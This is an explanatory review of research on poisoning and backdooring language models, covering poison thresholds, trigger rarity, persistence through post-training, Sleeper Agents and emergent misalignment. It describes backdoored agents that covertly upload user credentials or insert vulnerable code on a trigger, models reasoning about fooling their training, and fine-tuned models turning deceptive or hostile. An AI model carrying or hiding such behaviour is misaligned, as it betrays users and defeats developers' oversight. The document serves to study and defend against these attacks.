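### A higher threshold for a coding agent

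*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) independently tested a more harmful target behaviour. The attacker fine-tunes and publishes an agent that does software tasks by issuing commands. Once the date in its instructions reaches a chosen year, the agent also uploads the user's credentials without mentioning it in its reply. The researchers built the training data from thousands of ordinary conversations, making two copies of each. The poisoned copy had the trigger year and one extra command, and the clean copy had an earlier year.

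One study fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 161 times, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor counted as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples.

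The failures at high poison rates are good evidence that the count matters. Pallakonda and colleagues also grouped the runs by poison rate and saw no steady trend, but this evidence is less convincing. The backdoor was installed in none of the 18 runs with a rate below 15%, in 22 of 48 between 25% and 35%, in 6 of 17 between 35% and 45%, and in all 4 above 65%. This looks like an upward trend with a dip in the middle. Some trend is inevitable because adding poisoned examples raises both the count and the rate. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are better evidence about poison in a very large clean dataset.

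Exceeding the threshold does not guarantee success either. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in their random seed, but their success rates were 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses were within 0.007 of one another, so a developer could not have used the loss to tell which two runs had passed 90%.

Pallakonda and colleagues do not explain why their threshold is so much higher than 250. The gap is even wider when compared with the fine-tuning of GPT-3.5, which is the closer comparison and needed only 50 to 90 examples. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of success. Souly and colleagues counted a clear rise in perplexity as a successful pretraining attack, whereas a *SilentCall* run with a success rate of 88.6% counts as a failure.

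The task was probably harder too. The agent had to produce one exact command alongside the correct one, in the right format, while a model that writes gibberish doesn't need to produce any particular output. The trigger was also less distinctive than an odd string. Every clean example contained a year in the same place, so the model had to learn to behave differently for one particular year. Bowen and colleagues also used a year as the trigger, and most of the OpenAI models they tested failed to learn that backdoor from up to 100 examples.

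The training method might also contribute to the gap. Pallakonda and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. But Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's service uses a similar method. If so, LoRA alone cannot explain the gap. Neither team changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

### Why clean data may fail to dilute a backdoor

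The main proposed explanation for why the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant is that clean data hardly ever contains the trigger. This is still a hypothesis, but a simple calculation shows how it would work.

Imagine a model that only keeps counts. It has seen k poisoned documents in which the target behaviour follows the trigger. It has also seen N clean documents, and in a fraction q of those, normal text follows the trigger. The model then estimates

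P(target behaviour | trigger) = k / (k + qN)

If the trigger never occurs in clean text, q is 0 and the estimate is 100%, however large N is. Poison meant to change the model's behaviour everywhere has no trigger, so every clean document counts as evidence against it. Then q is 1 and the estimate is k/(k + N), the poison rate.

With 250 poisoned documents and 100 million clean ones, the estimate is 100% if no clean document contains the trigger, 96% if ten do, and 20% if a thousand do. For an attack without a trigger, it is 0.00025%. Real models do not work by counting, and the formula cannot explain why attacks with 100 poisoned documents fail. It does show how, under the same learning process, one attack could depend on the number of poisoned documents and another on their share of the training data.

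*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) proves a related point for molecule classifiers. Adding a backdoor to a clean classifier can increase its error on clean data by at most the share of clean examples that contain the trigger and do not belong to the attacker's target class. If there are no such examples, the backdoor does not increase error on clean data, and training on more clean examples of the same kind does not penalize the backdoor.

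The results of Souly and colleagues fit the hypothesis but don't really test it, because all their triggers were rare. In their Llama experiments, every dataset had as many untriggered harmful requests, answered with refusals, as poisoned ones. The additional clean data consisted only of harmless examples, which contained no evidence about how to respond to the trigger. By contrast, the effect of Phantom Transfer, an attack meant to shift a model's attitudes generally, varied with the poison rate.

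Stronger support comes from experiments in which clean data made a backdoor more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to recognise handwritten digits. Its training data included 500 poisoned pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label, 7. It also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the researchers put the patch on new pictures of those four digits, the classifier classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this figure to 60.5%.

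The first classifier could fit its training data by treating every digit from 0 to 4 as a 7 and ignoring the patch. The additional pictures ruled that out. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a regression model, which in simplified form is

behaviour = a × task + b × trigger

Let a and b be the contributions of the task and the trigger to the behaviour. The task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned examples, so these examples establish only that a + b = 1. The researchers argue that training then tends to attribute the behaviour to the task. A clean example with the same task but neither the trigger nor the behaviour implies that a = 0, so b must equal 1 and the behaviour is attributed to the trigger.

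Adding clean data can make a poisoning attack on a language model more effective. In one experiment, fine-tuning on 5,000 poisoned examples alone produced no backdoor, but adding 100,000 similar clean examples made the backdoor work 72% of the time. Training for equally long on the poisoned examples alone did not have this effect, and removing the trigger from the poisoned examples made the effect disappear. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, even with plenty of clean data.

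These experiments support the idea that clean data without the trigger does not counteract a backdoor. They also show that the number of poisoned examples does not alone determine whether an attack succeeds, since the same 5,000 examples had no effect in one training set but produced a backdoor in another.

An attacker who controls the whole dataset needs clean data to keep the backdoor hidden. In Pallakonda and colleagues' sweep, when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors activated on at most 2% of untriggered requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 backdoors stayed within that limit. With just 795 clean examples, the median backdoored model ran the malicious command on 94% of untriggered requests.

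Rarity in clean text is not enough to make a trigger effective. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a common-looking kind of file path worked much better than a string that almost never occurs in ordinary text. The comparison is imperfect because the path was part of the user's request, while the string was in unrelated material attached to the request. A direct test of whether rarity helps would vary only how often the trigger occurs in clean data. Neither Souly and colleagues nor Pallakonda and colleagues ran such a test.

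Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, put forward a different explanation, which concerns how networks learn. They analysed a single artificial neuron and calculated how strong a trigger must be, written α, when a fraction π of one class of the training data is poisoned. If the model can only reweight features it already has, then

α ∝ π^(−1/2)

If it can learn new features, it develops a detector for the trigger, and then

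α ∝ π^(−1/4)

If the attacker cuts the poisoned fraction by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times stronger in the first case but only about 3 times stronger in the second. Seddik and Seddik found the same advantage for feature learning in networks trained on synthetic data and on three image datasets.

They describe their theory as consistent with the constant count in language models, but it matches only partly. The theory uses the fraction of the data that is poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples, and a smaller fraction requires a stronger trigger. The poison rate fell 22-fold from Souly and colleagues' smallest model to their largest, so the theory would require a trigger about twice as strong, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. It is also unclear what trigger strength would mean for text, since the theory defines it as the distance by which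 the attacker shifts the input.

### Whether larger models learn poison faster

Bowen and colleagues isolated the effect of model size by fine-tuning 24 open models on the same data. The models came from eight families and had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers scored each model's harmful behaviour from 0 to 1 after fine-tuning and subtracted the score it had before fine-tuning.

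The larger models generally learned more from the same poisoned data. After five passes through the data, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a score about 0.15 higher for compliance with harmful requests and about 0.09 higher for hostility to Joe Biden. Both trends were statistically significant. For the backdoor that inserts vulnerable code, the increase was about 0.06 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.129).

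The Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less. When Bowen and colleagues left it out, the backdoor trend became significant too, but excluding a family after seeing its results is a weak basis for a conclusion. They note that the smallest Gemma 2 model was more vulnerable than others of its size, so the reversal may reflect that model's vulnerability more than any resistance in the larger ones.

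Every training set had 5,000 examples, so the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data always rose together, and the study cannot separate their effects. The results do make it plausible that faster learning in larger models could offset any slight dilution of the poison by clean data.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that the success of pretraining poisoning rises more steeply with model size. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. With the file-path trigger, the model with 0.6 billion parameters produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts. The share was 51.9% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 92.7% for the one with 4 billion. The researchers measured these rates after post-training, so the larger models may have learned the backdoor better, retained it better, or both.

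However, Hughes and colleagues found no consistent relationship between model size and susceptibility in their collection of fine-tuned backdoors, which covered models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Models with 1 and 4 billion parameters learned almost perfectly to label dangerous messages as safe. Llama 3.1 8B mislabeled them only 2% to 15% of the time, although it was the model most susceptible to backdoors that suppress refusal. The models belong to different families, so their original training may matter as much as their size.

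### Frontier models and more complex behaviours

The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, while developers now train their main models on trillions. The 250 poisoned documents made up one in 620,000 of that model's training tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would make up about one in 24 million.

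The number of poisoned documents an attack needs may not stay constant at that scale. The average gap between poisoned documents would grow from about 1 billion tokens to 40 billion, and in some of the Pythia runs, long stretches of clean training weakened the backdoor. A larger corpus is also more likely to contain the trigger by chance. However, larger models tend to learn faster, which would help the attacker. Training a model of that size from scratch to settle the question would be very expensive.

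More complex behaviours may need much more poison. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors in code or to bypass a model's safety training than to produce gibberish. The best evidence on quantity comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which tests smaller amounts of poison on a 4-billion-parameter agent with an odd string as the trigger. With about 500,000 short poisoned documents, the agent produced the malicious command on 20.0% of prompts, again counting a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. The rate was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the paper attributes the higher rate with 2,500 documents to noise.

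Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models. This suggests that the harder behaviour needs more poisoned data, but Souly and colleagues tested their models straight after pretraining, whereas the agent had also been through post-training. It may have learned the backdoor from the 2,500 documents and then mostly lost it during post-training.

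Even the agent's backdoor only required it to reproduce one fixed command. A more dangerous backdoor might insert a different flaw into each program the agent works on. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* leaves open whether any amount of poisoned pretraining data could durably plant such a behaviour.

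## Whether the effect survives later training

Souly and colleagues measured their pretraining attacks before any post-training, but developers rarely release a model in that state. They first train it further on clean examples, which might remove the poisoned behaviour. Researchers call an attack *persistent* if the behaviour survives this later training.

### Erasing, hiding or leaving a behaviour

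Clean training may fail to remove a backdoor, just as clean text may fail to dilute one, because clean data rarely contains the trigger. Similarly, if no prompt used in reinforcement learning contains the trigger, a model with a precise backdoor never shows the target behaviour during training, so that behaviour never gets a low score.

Networks use the same weights for many purposes, so unrelated training can damage a backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on clean data reduced the persistence of simple backdoors in two small models, to 0% in one with 1.5 billion parameters and to below 5% in one with 1 billion.

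Training can also hide a behaviour by teaching the model a new one that overrides it, while the old association stays in the weights. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites a study by Kotha and co-workers that explains ordinary forgetting this way. According to that study, fine-tuning skewed the model's inference about which task to perform but did not erase its abilities.

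Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, found signs of hiding in backdoored agents. They tested a defence for cases where the trigger is unknown. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave harmlessly when that trigger appears, hoping to remove both backdoors. In 115 runs, planting the second backdoor left the first fully working in 15 and weakened in 10. In another 19, the old trigger set off the new behaviour. The first backdoor was erased in the rest, which is 62% by these counts, though the paper reports about 56%. Training the model to behave harmlessly on the known trigger then removed nearly all the surviving backdoors.

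In that second step, some of the models learned to acknowledge the known trigger and then decline to act on it, so they still recognised it every time. In another model, intermediate layers still carried traces of the original trigger after its answers had returned to normal. A developer who checks only outputs would measure a success rate of 0% in such cases, the same as if training had erased the backdoor.

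### *Sleeper Agents* and an attempt to repeat it

The best-known work on persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), from Anthropic. The researchers installed the backdoors themselves, rather than poisoning a corpus and seeing what a model learned from it. They did this by fine-tuning models that already followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. One backdoor made a model write secure code if the prompt stated one year and exploitable code if it stated the next, and another responded to a fixed string.

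They then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, with reinforcement learning, and with adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None of these worked reliably, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In some settings, adversarial training instead taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so inputs that merely resembled the trigger set off the behaviour less often. A developer who tested the model with such inputs would have seen an improvement and might have thought the backdoor was gone.

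Evan Hubinger, the lead author, described the experiment in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). During safety training, the model saw only prompts that gave the earlier year, although the model that rated its answers did give vulnerable code low scores. The effect of this training sometimes carried over to the later year, though some people told Hubinger that it obviously could not and others that it obviously would. The most important factor was model size, with the largest models keeping the backdoor very robustly and the smallest losing it easily.

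Some of the models also learned to write out reasoning about how to fool the training process. This made the backdoor more robust in the largest models and less robust in the smallest. Hubinger considers the versions without such reasoning closest to data poisoning. The study examined what happens once a model has a backdoor, so it gives little indication of how easily an outsider could plant one.

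*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to reproduce the fixed-string backdoor in two open Llama models. The backdoor initially had a 100% success rate in every model. The researchers then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

| Model | Training algorithm | Normal answers generated with reasoning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
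|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Adam | No | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SOAP | Yes | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adam | Yes | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adam | No | Survived | Survived |

The smaller model's backdoor was the hardest to remove, and reasoning made backdoors easier to remove. Both results conflict with what *Sleeper Agents* found for its largest models. The results on size are not directly comparable, because *Sleeper Agents* varied size only in its reinforcement learning experiments.

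Training the models to talk like pirates seems to have hidden the backdoor rather than erased it, because the behaviour came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. In other runs, the backdoor faded early in the clean training and returned as that training continued, and the researchers could not identify why. Tripling the learning rate cut the training needed to remove a backdoor by a factor of more than ten, but it also somewhat reduced the models' general ability.

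These backdoors came from 37 million to 181 million tokens of dedicated training on an already finished model. An attacker who plants web pages has a much less direct way to teach the behaviour, and the model then goes through many more stages of training.

### Poison from pretraining

Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, where a web author might also place poison. They then used supervised fine-tuning and DPO to turn the models, which had 604 million to 7 billion parameters, into helpful and harmless chatbots.

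The researchers tried four attacks. After a trigger, the first made the model write gibberish, the second made it repeat its prompt (which could expose confidential instructions), and the third made it comply with harmful requests. The fourth gave the model the slanted belief and needed no trigger. The researchers counted an attack as persistent if the finished chatbot differed measurably from a clean control, and all but the harmful-compliance attack persisted. The gibberish attack persisted best, with gibberish in up to 100% of answers to triggered prompts and a clear effect even at a poison rate of 0.001%.

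The third attack did not make the poisoned models consistently less safe than the clean ones when the trigger was present, though the trigger often made their answers break down into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn to answer a harmful request coherently, because they had trained on only about 5% of the data in a full run. If so, the safety training had no working backdoor to remove, and the failure does not contradict *Sleeper Agents*, although it appears to. They measured most of the attacks systematically only after fine-tuning, so they could not compare the strength of each behaviour before and after.

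### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in agents

Later studies examined whether backdoors survive the training that turns a model into an agent. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) started with coding models that a dishonest supplier had backdoored. A developer then fine-tuned the models on records of solved tasks and trained them further by reinforcement learning.

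| Parameters | Success rate on delivery | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all the damage. Each figure comes from one attempt at each of 100 triggered prompts, so the changes during reinforcement learning amount to a single prompt. In a second test, where the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12%. That could also be chance, and Zhan and colleagues do not commit to a cause. They note that *Malice in Agentland* found a similar result in other kinds of agents, where reinforcement learning improved ordinary performance and left the backdoor intact.

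However, the largest model solved 33.7% of a set of benchmark tasks before the attack and only 6.7% afterwards, a drop that a customer would probably notice.

Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that reinforcement learning can strengthen a nearly dormant backdoor if the planted behaviour happens to earn reward. The rate of that behaviour on training prompts rose from at most 0.2% to between 40% and 98%.

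### A command-line agent poisoned in pretraining

In October 2026, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues combined the two lines of work in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned only the pretraining data. They then fine-tuned the models on about 150,000 clean examples, many of them command-line tasks, before preference training on 9,369 comparisons and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks. In each test, the attack succeeded if the finished agent produced the attacker's command.

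The researchers wrote the poisoned documents either as examples of the behaviour or as statements about it. The table gives the results for statements at a poison rate of 0.1%. Each figure is the mean of three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking file path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
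| Ordinary-looking file path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary-looking file path | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

The agent behind the paper's headline 92.7% therefore produces the command about half the time. For the rare string, it does so less than once in 50 attempts. If all prompts were equally likely to succeed, that rate would give at least one success on roughly 40% of prompts, so most of the successes must have come from a small group of prompts.

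Examples of the behaviour worked far less well than statements. With examples, the rate remaining in the largest model was 3.2% for the file path and 0.0% for the rare string, again counting one success in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest, only as a possible explanation, that clean conversations overwrite the pattern of response that examples teach but do not correct what statements teach, which is more like a fact.

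For the file path in the largest model, the success rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after fine-tuning, then stayed nearly level, at 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rise does not show that clean fine-tuning strengthened the association, because the test prompts used a chat format that the model had not yet learned after pretraining. The rate after pretraining also varied widely across the three runs, from 1.3% to 85.0%. The last two stages did little to a backdoor that was already active, but the experiment does not measure how much of the original association fine-tuning removed.

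The control models, trained without poison, never produced the command on any prompt at any stage. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it on a set of 300 ordinary command-line tasks, and their general ability matched that of the controls.

The file-path test used requests to set up software, but the paper does not report how often the poisoned models produced the command for similar requests without the path. The researchers excluded such requests from the rare-string test because they might act as a trigger on their own. Some of the 92.7% may therefore reflect the kind of request rather than the path, which would also help explain why the rare string did so much worse.

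Smaller amounts of poison had little or no lasting effect. The researchers tried 250 documents, the number that reliably produced gibberish for Souly and colleagues, in five runs covering all three model sizes. None of the finished agents ever produced the command. With 2,500 documents, the two smaller sizes stayed at or below 0.1%, compared with 1.4% for the largest model in its single run. The post-training was light by commercial standards, especially the reinforcement learning, and heavier training might remove more of the effect.

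### A preference that faded

In the training experiments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues tried to make models prefer one company to its rival, such as Boeing to Airbus, without any trigger. For each of three pairs of rivals, they wrote 60 short prompts with slanted answers, used 40 as poison and held back 20 for testing. They then pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety data.

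The score was how often a model preferred the slanted answer to the same answer with the names swapped, meaning that it gave the slanted answer the higher probability. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The *shift* is the poisoned model's score minus that of a clean model of the same size, and

share left = shift after fine-tuning ÷ shift after pretraining

| Parameters | Shift after pretraining (0.1% poison) | Shift after fine-tuning (0.1% poison) | Share left (0.1%) | Share left (0.01%) | Share left (0.001%) |
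|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% | 58% | 60% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% | 33% | 66% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% | 19% | 65% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% | 15% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% | 18% | 21% |

At the highest poison rate, models of every size picked up a similar slant in pretraining, but the larger ones lost more of it in later training. The share that remained fell from about 40% in the smallest model to under 15% in the two largest. It also fell with model size at the lower poison rates, though less steadily, and for two other ways of writing the poison. The individual figures are rough, since a shift of one or two points on 20 held-out prompts per pair is hard to distinguish from zero.

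### Why model size points in opposite directions

Hu and colleagues expect large commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their largest agent. Experiments by Graf and colleagues suggest that post-training may protect large models better than small ones. The two studies have the same highest poison rate but differ in nearly everything else.

| | Preference experiment | Agent experiment |
|---|---|---|
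| Behaviour | A general slant towards one company | One fixed command |
| Trigger | None | A file path or a rare string |
| Poison | Examples of the behaviour | Mainly statements about it |
| Model sizes | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Pretraining data | About 2.6 billion tokens for the smallest model, 52 billion for the largest | 100 billion tokens for every model |
| Later training | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning |
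| Measure | Share of the original shift that remained | Success rate after the last stage |

The different measures are not enough to reconcile the results. A final success rate could rise with model size even if larger models forgot more, provided that they had also learned the behaviour better. But in the preference experiment at 0.1% poison, the shift that remained after fine-tuning also shrank with size, from 7.4 points to 2.6. The trend among the agents did not arise from counting one success in 32 attempts as a success, because their success rate per attempt rose just as clearly.

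The amount of poisoned data does not explain the disagreement either. In the preference experiment, the largest model was trained on about 20 times as much poisoned data as the smallest and still retained less of the effect. Every agent in the main comparison was trained on the same amount.

The trigger is the most plausible explanation. Ordinary chat data directly affects how a model answers questions in general, and a larger model may learn more from it, which would weaken an untriggered slant. The same data contains nothing about what to do after a trigger. However, Zhang and colleagues tested the same kind of slant in models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that it persisted, with no clear relation to size. The decline may therefore depend on the particular fine-tuning data, or on the very small models at the low end of the range.

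The trend for agents is also less certain than it looks. At a 0.1% poison rate, success rose with model size for both triggers. But in single runs with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string as the trigger, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. These models trained on 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, so more clean data may have weakened the backdoor in the largest. Long stretches of clean data had this effect in some of Souly and colleagues' runs. Alternatively, the 20.8% may be a fluke, since it is five times the average for models of that size at a 0.1% poison rate.

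Research on ordinary forgetting does not settle whether poisoning survives later training, because studies disagree on how model size affects forgetting. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that small models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress, while larger models kept more. Luo and co-workers, cited in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that forgetting grew with size.

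A decisive experiment would plant one harmless behaviour, such as a preference between two brands, in two sets of models, so that one set shows it everywhere and the other only after a trigger. Each set would include models from well below 1 billion parameters to well above 4 billion. The researchers would train each size several times and give every model the same clean post-training. They would measure the preference in the same way before and after each stage, using a format that freshly pretrained models can already handle. They would also need to run the comparison both with a fixed corpus and with a corpus that grows in proportion to the model.

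If larger models kept more of the triggered preference and less of the general one, the trigger would explain the disagreement. If they kept less of both preferences, the agents' trend would probably come from better learning in pretraining, and heavier post-training might reverse it. If they kept more of both, the fading preference would seem specific to very small models or to one fine-tuning recipe.

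## Effects that the poisoned examples do not spell out

In the attacks described so far, the poisoned examples contain the behaviour that the attacker wants. For example, training on documents that switch to German after a cue makes a model do the same, and anyone who finds the documents can tell what behaviour they train. But fine-tuning can also change a model's answers on subjects that none of the examples mention, and these changes are much harder to predict from the dataset.

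This is possible because training constrains the model's outputs only on the inputs it trains on. Two sets of weights can fit those inputs about equally well,

L_train(θ₁) ≈ L_train(θ₂)

and still give different answers to everything else. For example, a model that writes insecure code for unsuspecting users may have learned nothing more than a bad coding habit. It may also have become generally hostile to its users, which fits the same examples. The outcome depends partly on what the model learned in pretraining and on settings such as the learning rate, and a reader of the dataset can see neither.

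### Insecure code and harmful advice

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. On topics unrelated to programming, the model then behaved deceptively, gave malicious advice and produced arguments that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. Experts they surveyed before publication had not expected it.

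The best clue to the cause comes from a control experiment by Betley and colleagues. When they added a benign reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on computer security, the misalignment did not appear. The examples still taught the model to write vulnerable code, so the code alone can't be responsible. The added reason changed what the answers implied about whoever was giving them, because code that would otherwise have looked like sabotage was now helpful.

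The size of the effect is in dispute, partly because of how the test questions were chosen. The best-known figure for GPT-4o, 20%, comes from eight questions that the researchers selected. One critic pointed out in an online discussion that the rate was only 5.7% on questions fixed in advance, about the same as the 5.2% for a jailbroken version of GPT-4o. The critic also objected that nobody outside the team knew how it had chosen the eight.

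Another team repeated the insecure-code training on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for programming. The trained model gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. The same data did not misalign the ordinary chat version of the model.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% on the eight selected questions, 5.7% on those fixed in advance |
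| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Insecure code | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Bad medical, financial or sports advice | 18% to 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unpopular aesthetic preferences | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answers on scatological themes | 4.5% |

Whether 6% is a lot depends on what it is compared with. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) puts the noise floor for an unmodified model at one bad answer in a 72-question test, or about 1.4%. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, made a tougher comparison by fine-tuning Llama on harmless but odd data, which gave the last two rates in the table. When they rescored the same answers with different judges and thresholds, the measured rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

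The 6% result is therefore weak evidence that the code's insecurity matters. However, some researchers count the odd datasets as further causes of emergent misalignment rather than as a baseline for it. The experiment that gave a benign reason for the code is better evidence than any of the headline rates, because it changed the code's apparent purpose but kept the code insecure.

The team that obtained the 6% also obtained the much higher rates for bad advice, and fewer than 1% of those answers were incoherent. The critic replied that the leap from bad medical advice to bad relationship advice is much shorter than the leap from code to advice. The team considered it a long leap from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting that a user murder her husband.

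Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, argue that the usual test counts too many behaviors as emergent misalignment. A model trained on risky financial advice may give risky advice when asked about money, which is what it was trained to do. It may also bring up finance when asked an open question, such as what it wishes for, which they regard as overfitting. They reserve the term "emergent" for a general change of character, such as hostility to humans whatever the subject.

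Hao and Andrews fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on five ordinary datasets, and the usual test flagged some misalignment. Many of the flagged answers had explanations other than misalignment. For instance, a model trained on fiction answered a serious question about scuba diving with a rambling story. When Hao and Andrews told the judge to ignore such cases, only traces of misalignment remained. Jan Betley, the original paper's first author, replied that such overcounting matters more for comparing the effect's strength between models than for deciding whether the effect exists.

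### Differences between models

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark that meets several of these objections. It measures eight behaviours with 3,202 test items and leaves out items on the subject of the training data. For twelve of the thirteen training datasets, there is also a control model trained on the same prompts with good answers. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

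Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the behaviour now always occurs. The control models hardly shifted. The table gives the averages for the misaligned datasets.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
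| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Model size does not explain the order. Ministral's score may partly reflect its loss of ability, and Qwen3.8's may reflect its unusual architecture, much of which the fine-tuning method could not change. The deception figures make the changes look larger than they are. The models gave deceptive answers 46% to 70% of the time before fine-tuning, so Gemma 4's shift of 0.425 is a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

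Training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models on the original eight questions. It shifted discrimination by 0.18, but the benchmark scores discrimination against reference answers, so a model that had only become worse at answering would also score badly. There was only one training run for each combination of model and dataset, so these findings don't refute the GPT-4o result, but they suggest that it depends heavily on the model and the training settings.

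A low score on the usual questions doesn't show that a dataset is safe either. When Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

Attempts to prevent emergent misalignment can also conceal it. Domingues and colleagues cite a study by Dubiński and colleagues in which models passed the standard tests after common countermeasures but still misbehaved in certain contexts, which is in effect an unintended backdoor.

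### Personas and inductive backdoors

Betley and another group of co-workers then tried to produce such effects on purpose. Schneier (2026) reproduces their paper's summary in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*. In one experiment, they trained a model to give outdated names for birds, and it began to behave as though it were living in the nineteenth century even on unrelated subjects, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another, they trained a model on 90 harmless personal details that matched Hitler's biography but did not uniquely identify him. The model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

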